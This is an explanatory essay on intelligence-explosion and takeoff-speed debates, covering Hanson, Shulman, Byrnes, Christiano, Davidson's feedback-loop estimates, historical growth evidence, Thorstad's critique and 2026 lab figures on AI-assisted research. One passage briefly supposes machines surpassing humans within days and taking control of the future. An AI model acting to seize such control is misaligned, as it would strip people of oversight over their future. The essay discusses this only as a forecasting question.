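In the chapter "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson analyses the case he considers easiest, in which brain emulation arrives before any other human-level AI. He argues that cheap emulations would be worth many trillions of dollars, so a project with a 1% chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, but hardly anyone who controlled that much money would believe in the project. Once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within ten years.

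Eventually one group would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Hanson can't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubts that this group would be much more than a year ahead. It would then try many simplifications to make the emulation cheaper, checking that it stayed sane. He expects the first few tenfold cost reductions to be easy and later ones to be hard.

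The group would start selling emulations when they cost less than the wages of some profession. Selling would risk leaks, but he thinks the group couldn't resist the revenue. It would have to persuade regulators, and customers would have to reorganise their work, which could take months or years. In the meantime, another group might get its costs lower. The leader might earn trillions of dollars, and its country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but neither could ignore everyone else.

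The chapter predicts a new, faster rate of steady growth without giving a number. Earlier that year, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson had written that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might come to double every week or every month, or at some rate in between. He based this on how much growth had sped up in the farming and industrial revolutions. Doubling every month would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year.

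Hanson gives three reasons why emulations could have such an effect. A company can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can raise a human one, which by itself might double or quadruple the growth rate. The price of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and the price of workers who are computers would fall at that rate too. In a faster-growing economy, people would also put more money and effort into improving computers. None of this requires emulations to be more intelligent than people. Hanson therefore agrees that growth could become extremely fast, but expects it to involve the whole economy.

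### Shulman's reply

Shulman answers that the group with the first affordable emulations could use them to improve emulation. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the group no longer has to hire people or cooperate with competitors. It can copy its best researchers, run the copies fast while they learn whatever they lack, and then copy the trained versions. A few thousand people of mixed ability would have built the first version, but Shulman thinks that with a country's server farms the group could run many millions of copies of its best researchers.

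Even with a duplication penalty of λ = 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers would do in about 12 days what the original researchers would do in a year.

Shulman writes the process as an equation:

growth of knowledge = h × e

Here h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run, which rises as knowledge grows. Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times sooner, but whether growth accelerates or fades depends on how quickly e rises with knowledge. The equation therefore doesn't quite support his argument that ten times the hardware could turn slow progress into an explosion. Even so, a leader that moves ten times faster than its rivals gains a great advantage.

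A government could give the project its hardware. Shulman suggests that a private group could secretly earn the money to buy it. Fast emulations could produce music, games and books to sell online without revealing who made them. The group might also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who could lend it computers.

Hanson thinks this confuses having a valuable product with being good at improving it. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $100 an hour. If the leader uses the engineer for its own research, it gives up $100 an hour in rent, which is what a competitor would pay to hire the same engineer. The leader is richer, but an hour of the engineer's research costs both of them the same. Miller adds that a competitor with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed.

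Both points assume that the leader sells access and that competitors can learn how its technology works. Shulman expects the leader to keep its design secret and not sell access for a while, because the design becomes more valuable as the group improves it, and selling access could reveal it. If it does, competitors couldn't rent such researchers even with borrowed money.

AI companies now sell access to their systems but also use stronger ones that they haven't released. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), for example, describes a mathematical result from an unreleased research version of Claude. Hanson's economic argument applies well to the systems on sale, and Shulman's applies well to the unreleased ones.

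The first emulation, however, would probably not take anyone by surprise. Miller expects it to be very expensive and perhaps ten times slower than a person. A group with $300 million might rent $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, just long enough to prove the emulation works. Everyone would then know that cheaper emulations were coming, and competitors and governments would have years to prepare. Miller fears they would spend those years racing, with each country taking risks because it expected the others to.

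### A small team with a simple algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, defends a more extreme version of the local explosion in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes thinks that human intelligence rests on a fairly simple learning algorithm, which language models lack. One reason to think it is simple is that the instructions for building a brain have to fit into the genome. The cortex also consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes believes it works more or less as one general learning method. People with this kind of brain invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

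Once somebody discovers the algorithm, Byrnes expects the rest to go quickly:

- One gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run a mind of human ability at human speed.
- It would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one far better than people at almost everything.
- This would take between almost no time and two years.
- A full training run would take perhaps a couple of weeks, with the work spread over several processors.

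Recursive self-improvement might speed this up further, but Byrnes doesn't think it is necessary. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could afford to build such a mind, and a superhuman one might appear before anyone had sold an earlier version.

Byrnes's estimate of computing power is the easiest to compare with others, and it is very low. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts human learning at about 10²⁴ operations, which would take over 300 years on a graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. So Byrnes must be assuming that the brain's learning takes far less computation than that. Nobody can check this assumption until someone finds the algorithm.

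Byrnes accepted that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but argued that even a very profitable idea can go undiscovered for a long time. He gave examples of simple ideas that people were slow to find, such as wheels on suitcases, and pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 that nobody had proved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. AI has since begun to solve famous problems that people had long failed to solve, and it might also help to find Byrnes's algorithm. In that case, a large company with many chips seems more likely to find it than a small team. Byrnes expected language models to be no more than useful research tools, comparable to a search engine, but said that the danger would be much the same even if they made the discovery themselves.

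His strongest evidence is the brain. It proves that an algorithm with these abilities exists, and after decades of work nobody knows what it is. But it doesn't show that the algorithm is simple enough for a small team to finish in a year or two.

### Christiano's case for a continuous rise

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argues that powerful AI is unlikely to arrive without weaker versions coming first. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so somebody will probably build it first. A slightly worse version of a superhuman AI would already transform the world, since it would make the economy grow almost as fast as the better version would and be almost as useful to an army. When the better version appeared, it would have to compete with others nearly as good.

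Christiano turned this into a testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, as quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later debate. Output would have to grow about 19% a year for four years, compared with under 5% when it doubles every 15 years. People often call this "slow takeoff", although it would be far faster than any growth the world economy has had. Christiano still gives the fast alternative about a one-in-three chance.

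A continuous rise can also be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses an earlier model by Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. The article compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, a descent that is continuous but very steep.

Byrnes replies that a slow rise would require some obstacle that keeps a system useful but not superhuman through hundreds of person-years of work. Developers could make up for a weak algorithm with larger networks, faster chips or more copies, so the obstacle would have to be something else, and Byrnes can't think of one. He compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which was much harder to bring up to the level of a skilled player than to improve from there. If developers did get stuck, about 100,000 papers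 on the details of the brain could help them. In a note from July 2026, Byrnes adds that language models went through a long series of improvements because they needed huge amounts of data and computing, and that brain-like AI wouldn't share that need.

Christiano's side has a good argument that a half-finished version of the new algorithm might become useful, and attract money and competitors, well before it could reach human ability unaided, if developers trained it on human writing or combined it with an existing language model. It would then surprise everyone else only if its developers kept it secret or failed to notice how useful it was. Byrnes's quick rise is most plausible if the algorithm does almost nothing until all its parts are in place.

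Even if Christiano is right that progress will be continuous, one group might pull ahead. A company could improve its systems smoothly but so quickly that competitors a few months behind could never catch up. His prediction could also fail without a sudden jump in technology. If AI improved rapidly inside laboratories but most businesses were slow to adopt it, economic output might hardly grow until superhuman AI was available.

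### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues divide self-improvement into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training methods and data that produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that makes each chip better. Companies such as NVIDIA (chip design), TSMC (manufacturing) and ASML (machines for chip factories) do this work now. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine and transport raw materials, build more factories and make more chips.

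The room for growth in each loop is the increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) before it reaches physical limits. These are Davidson and colleagues' rough estimates:

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new system | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Months to change factories, then many months to print the chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
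| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

These chances don't account for regulation, war and other human obstacles. They are higher for the slower loops, hardware research and chip production, because those loops have simpler ways to keep growing. In past hardware research, doubling all the inputs led to about five doublings in computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as materials don't run short. The software loop, by contrast, depends on finding new ideas.

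The loops would add to each other. Davidson and colleagues put the probability that progress would accelerate at about 75% if the software and chip technology loops ran together, and about 90% if all three did. The total room for growth would be a factor of 10¹⁸ with two loops and 10²³ with three. Space-based solar power that captured all the sun's energy would raise it to 10³². Some of these gains are very remote. Chips of the current kind could improve only about a hundredfold, and the rest of the millionfold gain from chip technology would require operating close to Landauer's limit, where computing becomes very difficult.

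AI will probably take over software research first, because AI companies can collect records of their own researchers' work and that work happens entirely on computers. Chip research is harder to take over because chip researchers work at other companies, learn much of their skill from experienced colleagues, and have to test their ideas in physical experiments. Building factories also requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

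### How one loop could start the next

The software loop could run for a while and then stop without leading to anything faster. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, software becomes about a thousand times more efficient before progress slows. That is about the same as the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. The loops that involve hardware start later and are slow at first, but eventually become very fast.

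In a quicker scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AIs find faster ways to redesign chips and build factories, so the hardware feedback loops are already fast before software reaches its limits. In the slowest scenario, neither software nor chip research is enough to accelerate growth. Growth begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as robots expand the whole industry.

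The better the new chips are, the sooner the second loop takes effect. Davidson and colleagues estimate, from the growth of NVIDIA's sales, that factories need about 12 months to print as many AI chips as already exist. A new design twice as good would therefore raise total computing power by about 17% in its first month of production, and one ten times as good would raise it by 83%. Printing can start within weeks of finishing a design if the factories don't need new machines. A new manufacturing process takes longer because someone has to build and install the machines.

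Davidson and colleagues consider it very unlikely that AI will go from human-level to superhuman in minutes, hours or days, because computing power is limited and training a new system takes about three months. Today's systems already use a large part of the world's best chips, so they also seem much less likely to suddenly get 10,000 times as much hardware, as the AI in Yudkowsky's example does. A system as small as the one Byrnes imagines still could. In the long run, the hardware loops could become extremely fast. Fruit flies, each with its own small brain, can double in number in about a day, which suggests that factories might one day multiply chips at a similar rate.

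A single company with enough chips could run the software loop alone. The chip technology loop would also need the chip industry's suppliers, many of them in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The chip production loop would require mines, power stations and builders as well. Davidson and colleagues expect China and the Gulf states to do well because they can expand industry quickly. So a local explosion, as Yudkowsky describes, is most plausible at the beginning. The longer it continued, the more of the economy it would have to involve, which is closer to Hanson's view.

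### What money can buy

Investors can speed up the hardware loops, but only as fast as suppliers can expand. A new chip factory takes years to produce any chips, so during a software explosion lasting a few months, extra money would mostly move existing chips from one owner to another.

That limits how far a leader can get by spending. A company with a tenth of the world's AI chips could increase its computing power at most tenfold by buying or renting all the others, and a company with half of them could only double it. Either company would have to outbid the chips' current users, and the price would rise as it bought. Once it had all the chips, it would have to wait for new ones or make better use of those it had.

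If a company needs a competitor's data centre, the competitor can also demand a share of the profits or access to the new system. Hanson suggests that developers could exchange shares in each other's companies in advance, so that they all gain if one succeeds. A government could override such deals by seizing the chips or giving them to one project, which is why Shulman expects governments to take over any leading project they notice.

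None of this would slow down Byrnes's small team much, since it could buy all the hardware it needed in a shop. How much chip supply would limit growth therefore depends on whether powerful AI needs large data centres.

### Signs of a local or a shared explosion

Several observations could help show which kind of explosion is more likely. If a company keeps an important method secret and competitors still match its results within a few months, that would support Hanson's view. If the leader's advantage grows as AI does more of its research, that would support Shulman's. A small system that learned difficult skills from few examples, using hardware anyone could buy, would be early evidence for Byrnes's view. It would be especially worrying if that system improved greatly after only a few weeks of work.

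It also matters whether companies sell access to their best systems. When they do so quickly, customers and competitors can use the same artificial researchers, and the gains spread through the economy. If companies keep the best systems for their own research for longer and longer, outsiders could easily underestimate how far ahead they are.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a longstanding result related to the Riemann hypothesis. About a month later, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. So at least two companies were using AI to make original discoveries at about the same time, which fits a close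 race better than a single runaway leader. But they worked on different problems, so the dates don't measure the gap between them. Rankings of public models couldn't have measured it either, because neither system was on sale.

Whether a lead is large enough depends on how long the software loop would last. Suppose it runs for six months and then slows down because few improvements are left. A competitor that has as many chips and starts one month later might be far behind midway through, but it would reach about the same level a month after the leader. If it started a year later, the leader would already have finished. The leader could widen a one-month gap by using its temporary advantage to buy up chips, steal secrets or sabotage the competitor's work.

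## What past growth and invention suggest

In their debate, Hanson argued mainly from the past growth of the world economy and Yudkowsky from the evolution of the human brain. Other writers have used the history of industrial research and sudden inventions. None of these cases involved minds designing better minds for many generations, so each bears on only part of the argument.

### The evolution of the human brain

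Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, a modest difference that arose over roughly five million years, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky infers that gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially more hardware or effort. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

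He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, later generations would evolve smaller brains and use the energy for something else. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better brain design must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. In the same way, better software might make extra chips more valuable to an AI.

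The fossil record can't show how large these returns were. Yudkowsky calls his comparison of evolutionary periods "incredibly oversimplified", and selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so the returns may also have levelled off.

The main objection is that most human progress came from culture rather than better brains. People with essentially modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years without farming, and the advances since then have come from accumulated knowledge. If learning to accumulate knowledge was a threshold, humans have already crossed it, and a better brain might not bring another gain of that size.

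Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could pass skills directly between brains. He adds that humans may be only just past the threshold, since they can't copy a complete skill into another person's head, whereas AIs could copy skills this way. He also notes the counterargument that going from no accumulation to a little may matter far more than going from a little to perfect copying.

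Brains and culture developed together, so we can't use the record to separate their effects. The record is still evidence against a limit on intelligence just above the level of an ape. It doesn't show whether gains in intelligence compound, because better brains didn't make natural selection any better at design. It is also a poor guide to how fast intelligence could grow. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can write a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day.

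### Population and economic growth

Economic history contains a loop in which improvements increase the number of improvers. The economist Michael Kremer described it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. Kremer found that for most of history the growth rate of the world's population rose in proportion to its size.

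He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. Eurasia and Africa together had the most people, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by level of technology. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a similar pattern in the world economy, which grew faster as it became larger.

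Hanson instead divides history into separate periods of steady exponential growth. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* gives these doubling times, which rest on educated guesses by economic historians:

| Period | Time for the world economy to double | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | 280 times |
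| Industry, since the Second World War | 15 years | 60 times |

If another transition sped up growth 60 to 280 times, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's extrapolation in 2000 gave a doubling time of days or weeks, and he wrote that "very large changes are actually to be expected within the next century". Two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from. The economist David Roodman points out in a reply to *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that, by the same reasoning, yet another transition would follow the next one within days, and the economy would then double in seconds.

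### How good the early data are

Roodman was replying to Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), which questions whether growth accelerated for ten thousand years. As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The archaeological data, which are somewhat better, fit the theory slightly worse. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that may have happened only once. Garfinkel also thinks Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

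In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too uncertain to use. An error of 50% in the population at AD 1 would be enough to remove the apparent acceleration. But he still thought that continuous acceleration with random setbacks was a simpler theory than three separate growth rates, and that it fit the data since 1500, which are better.

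Roodman had fitted an equation to the size of the world economy, y:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is above 0, the economy eventually reaches infinity. Kremer's finding corresponds to B = 1, which means an economy ten times larger grows ten times as fast. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55, in which case the larger economy would grow about 3.5 times as fast. He therefore argues that growth could accelerate even if Kremer's exact figure is wrong. However, when he fitted the model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance that the economy would be as large as it actually was in 1820. He concludes that growth may come in bursts, and that these may all be in the past.

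Holden Karnofsky has used the pattern of accelerating growth to argue that this century could be the most important in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls the pattern a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the data. The data since 1500 are fairly good evidence that a feedback loop between people and ideas can speed up for a few centuries, even as ideas become harder to find, but the evidence for the previous ten thousand years is poor.

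### Why the acceleration stopped

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but its growth rate peaked in the 1960s. In the mid-2020s the population was a little over eight billion. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

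The usual explanation is that people had fewer children as they became richer. Extra output no longer produced extra people, which broke Kremer's loop. If computer programs did the research, extra output could buy more computers to run more of these programs, and the loop could start again.

Falling birth rates can't fully explain the slowdown, because the number of researchers kept growing much faster than the population. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that American growth from better methods, rather than from more workers or machines, fell from 0.75% a year before the 1970s to 0.25% afterwards. Having many more researchers might therefore restart the loop but not keep it accelerating for long.

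### How many researchers each improvement takes

For decades, engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

Other fields show a similar decline. In medicine, according to figures cited by Thorstad, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In farming, rich countries spent over 60% more on research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields grew 15% more slowly, so each dollar bought only about half as much growth.

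Moore's law produced about 21 doublings in chip density between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the researchers were software running on the chips, and twice the density meant twice as many researchers for the same money, each doubling would supply 100% more of them and progress would accelerate. In the standard model, 21 doublings in density for about four in research effort means that r, the returns to research, is about 5.

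Yudkowsky makes the same point about Intel, whose research spending grew exponentially, but more slowly than the computing power of its chips. Drugs and crops are different because a better drug or wheat variety doesn't create more researchers.

The history of chips shows that growth can accelerate despite a large fall in research productivity, provided each improvement adds enough researchers. But the calculation doesn't show that AI research will accelerate. Chip research also needs laboratories and factories, which nobody can copy like software, and transistors can't keep shrinking for another 21 doublings. For AI software, the most careful estimates of r are much closer to 1 than to 5.

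### Sudden jumps in technology

An intelligence explosion might instead begin with one very large step. The research group AI Impacts looked for such steps in nearly forty measures of technology, including the size of ships and the explosive power of weapons relative to their weight. For each measure, it recorded the best result achieved by each date and projected the earlier trend forward. It used this projection to calculate how many years of ordinary progress each new record represented.

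They found ten jumps that were clearly equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The first atomic bombs represented thousands of years of progress in explosive power per kilogram, and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, represented several centuries of progress in ship size. The researchers often chose measures because they suspected a jump, so the counts exaggerate how common jumps are.

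A jump in one measure also needn't bring a jump in others. The first atomic bombs didn't clearly make explosions cheaper, and the *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure. An AI could similarly suddenly get much better at mathematics without getting much better at designing its successor.

The survey makes it hard to dismiss a sudden jump in AI as impossible, but gives little reason to expect one in any particular year. It is even weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, because inventions such as large ships don't design their successors. An intelligence explosion could also happen without a sudden jump, through many small improvements in quick succession.

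### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad combines several of these historical patterns in "Against the singularity hypothesis". He defines the hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that growth would then be so fast for so long. In one model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

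He gives five reasons for doubt, one of which is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and the hypothesis usually requires faster growth. In the discussion under *Summary*, an online digest of the paper, a reader replied that accelerating growth is one of history's more reliable patterns, so expecting more of it isn't extraordinary. That reply depends on the early data that Garfinkel criticised, and it concerns economic output rather than intelligence.

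Thorstad also argues that good ideas will become harder to find for AIs too, because the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher. He says that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds. But the supply of researchers compounds too. If the effort required rises 14% each round, it grows by a factor of about 16 over 21 rounds, while a research workforce that doubles each round grows by a factor of two million. The argument is much stronger if improvements add researchers slowly.

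His third reason is bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of an algorithm's running time can't be cut, the whole algorithm can run at most ten times faster. He adds that a single bottleneck would halt an explosion, but that doesn't follow from this example. A tenfold speed-up is still large, and researchers can work on the slow part next. But he is right that growth over many orders of magnitude would require them to overcome one bottleneck after another.

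Growth also meets physical limits. Chips are hard to cool, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits make endless growth impossible, but they don't show that growth would stop near the human level. They also do little to slow improvements in software.

Thorstad's fifth reason is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance. He cites a study that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips rose by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

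This is good evidence that hardware alone won't produce an explosion, but better software can do a lot with the same hardware. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, with Deep Rybka 3, a later program that was rated about 500 points higher and used about a fifth of the computing power. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale used to measure it, as chess ratings show.

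### His objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then argues that the main philosophical defences of the hypothesis don't overcome these doubts. Chalmers used Turing's contribution to the computer as evidence that small differences in ability produce large differences in what people design. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest ideas were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave Chalmers with little evidence that the gains would continue.

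Bostrom's argument is more detailed. It uses this equation:

growth of intelligence = design effort ÷ recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Bostrom suggests that it might be low after the first brain emulation, because developers could simplify the emulation, give it more knowledge, or buy more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements might come quickly at first, but sees no evidence that the pace would last. Bostrom also suggests that an AI might improve rapidly after one clever software idea, or once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad says these suggestions merely restate the hope behind the hypothesis.

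Bostrom gets infinite growth by assuming that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, halves each time its intelligence doubles. He bases this on computer capacity, which he says doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that research on chips grew 18-fold, and that doubling a computer's capacity doesn't double its intelligence.

The 18-fold increase in effort makes little difference. If we measure capacity by chip density, and effort grows in proportion to capacity, Bostrom's assumption makes the speed of growth proportional to capacity squared. Allowing for the extra effort lowers the power from 2 to about 1.8, but capacity still reaches infinity in a finite time with any power above 1. The other objection is much more damaging, because more capacity can mean more artificial researchers of the same ability. Bostrom's argument depends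 on them becoming more intelligent, and the history of hardware doesn't show that they would.

### Later exchanges

Tom Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini answer Thorstad in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. They also give a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. A talk abstract, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly says that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

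In Into AI Safety's October 2025 interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad rejects the weak version of the singularity hypothesis as a retreat. He says defenders of the hypothesis used to mean accelerating growth to far beyond human intelligence, and anyone who now means less is making a different claim that needs its own argument. He acknowledges that some researchers have built models that support rapid growth.

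Evidence that AI could speed up progress isn't evidence that progress would keep accelerating. But a speedup alone could matter a great deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, for example, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. That requires progress to become ten times faster, but not to keep accelerating.

Another dispute was about how long the acceleration has to last. A reader of *Summary* asked why a few days wouldn't be enough, if machines passed humans in that time and took control of the future. Thorstad replied that a short acceleration would be like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but didn't transform the world as completely as the hypothesis predicts. He added that a few enormous leaps might do so, but that this would abandon the original idea of recursive self-improvement.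 His answer works only if growth starts slowly, because a brief acceleration could be enough if each round was very fast and the machines were already close to the human level.

A reader of *Rebooting the singularity* questioned its assumption that twice as many AIs do twice as much research, because copies of an AI are identical, while each new human researcher brings different ideas, training and experience. Kirk-Giannini replied that a company hiring more people eventually has to accept weaker candidates, whereas every copy of an imaginary researcher called Ava would be as good as the original and could learn a different specialty. The reader agreed that a few copies would be nearly that useful but expected further copies to add less and less, because a company staffed only by Avas would share her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory".

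### Whether precedents can settle the matter

In 2001, Yudkowsky asked Ray Kurzweil about a graph that showed Moore's law continuing at its usual pace after computers became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this treats the trend as more basic than the engineers who produce it. In about 21 hours, minds running a million times faster than human minds could experience as much time as passed between Socrates's birth and Turing's death. He sees no reason why such minds should still need 18 months to develop a better chip.

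The economist Robert Lucas made a similar objection, now called the Lucas critique, that a pattern in past data may break down when the behaviour that produced it changes. For example, thieves have never robbed the gold vault at Fort Knox, but that doesn't mean the gold would be safe without guards.

People who prefer precedents answer that detailed theories about the future are often wrong. Roodman thinks comparisons that ignore the details can improve forecasts, partly by making people re-examine their assumptions. But it is hard to choose the right comparison. Self-improving AI might resemble the invention of farming, the origin of life, or the many predicted upheavals that never happened, such as the end of the world in 2012. Yudkowsky calls arguments over this choice "reference class tennis". He would rather build one causal model that explains all the historical cases, but such a model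 contains quantities nobody has measured directly, such as how hard each invention was to find.

Precedents are most useful where the same causes would still operate, so the research on chips deserves the most weight. It measures both effort and results over decades, in a technology that AI depends on, and the fishing-out effect would apply to artificial researchers too. Economic growth since 1500 deserves somewhat less weight because many things besides the number of inventors changed at the same time, and the figures for earlier growth deserve very little. Human evolution is good evidence that modest changes to a brain can matter enormously, but it should hardly affect estimates of speed. The survey of jumps deserves little weight on either question. Direct measurements of AI systems doing AI research should count for more than any of these precedents, even though they cover only a few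 years.

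## What AI laboratories have measured so far

AI systems already help build their successors, but people still choose the goals and judge the results. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much of this work their systems do. It is harder to work out how much faster research has become, and harder still to tell whether the process could keep accelerating by itself.

### Agents at OpenAI

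According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September. This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, the AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 times as many hours as its people worked. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

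The 3.1 figure measures only running time, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, instead described it as more than three days of research output for each human day. The figure comes to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, which could be four agents running side by side for about six hours each. Some of those hours may go to failed attempts or to waiting for a program to finish.

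OpenAI researchers who run experiments ran more per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that period, so AI agents may not be the main reason for the increase.

Agents became better at finishing the tasks researchers gave them, but they often needed help. Someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents mostly wrote code, solved technical problems and monitored training runs. High-level planning made up a tiny part of their output, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

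AI help with technical problems may matter more than it sounds, because a researcher who would once have waited for a colleague can carry on working. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of OpenAI's main internal support channels, and one team has stopped holding the sessions where it used to help colleagues fix their experiments.

### Code and decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

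Claude does best when someone else has set a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these gains don't carry over to real training runs.

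In another test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

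Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with human ones. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

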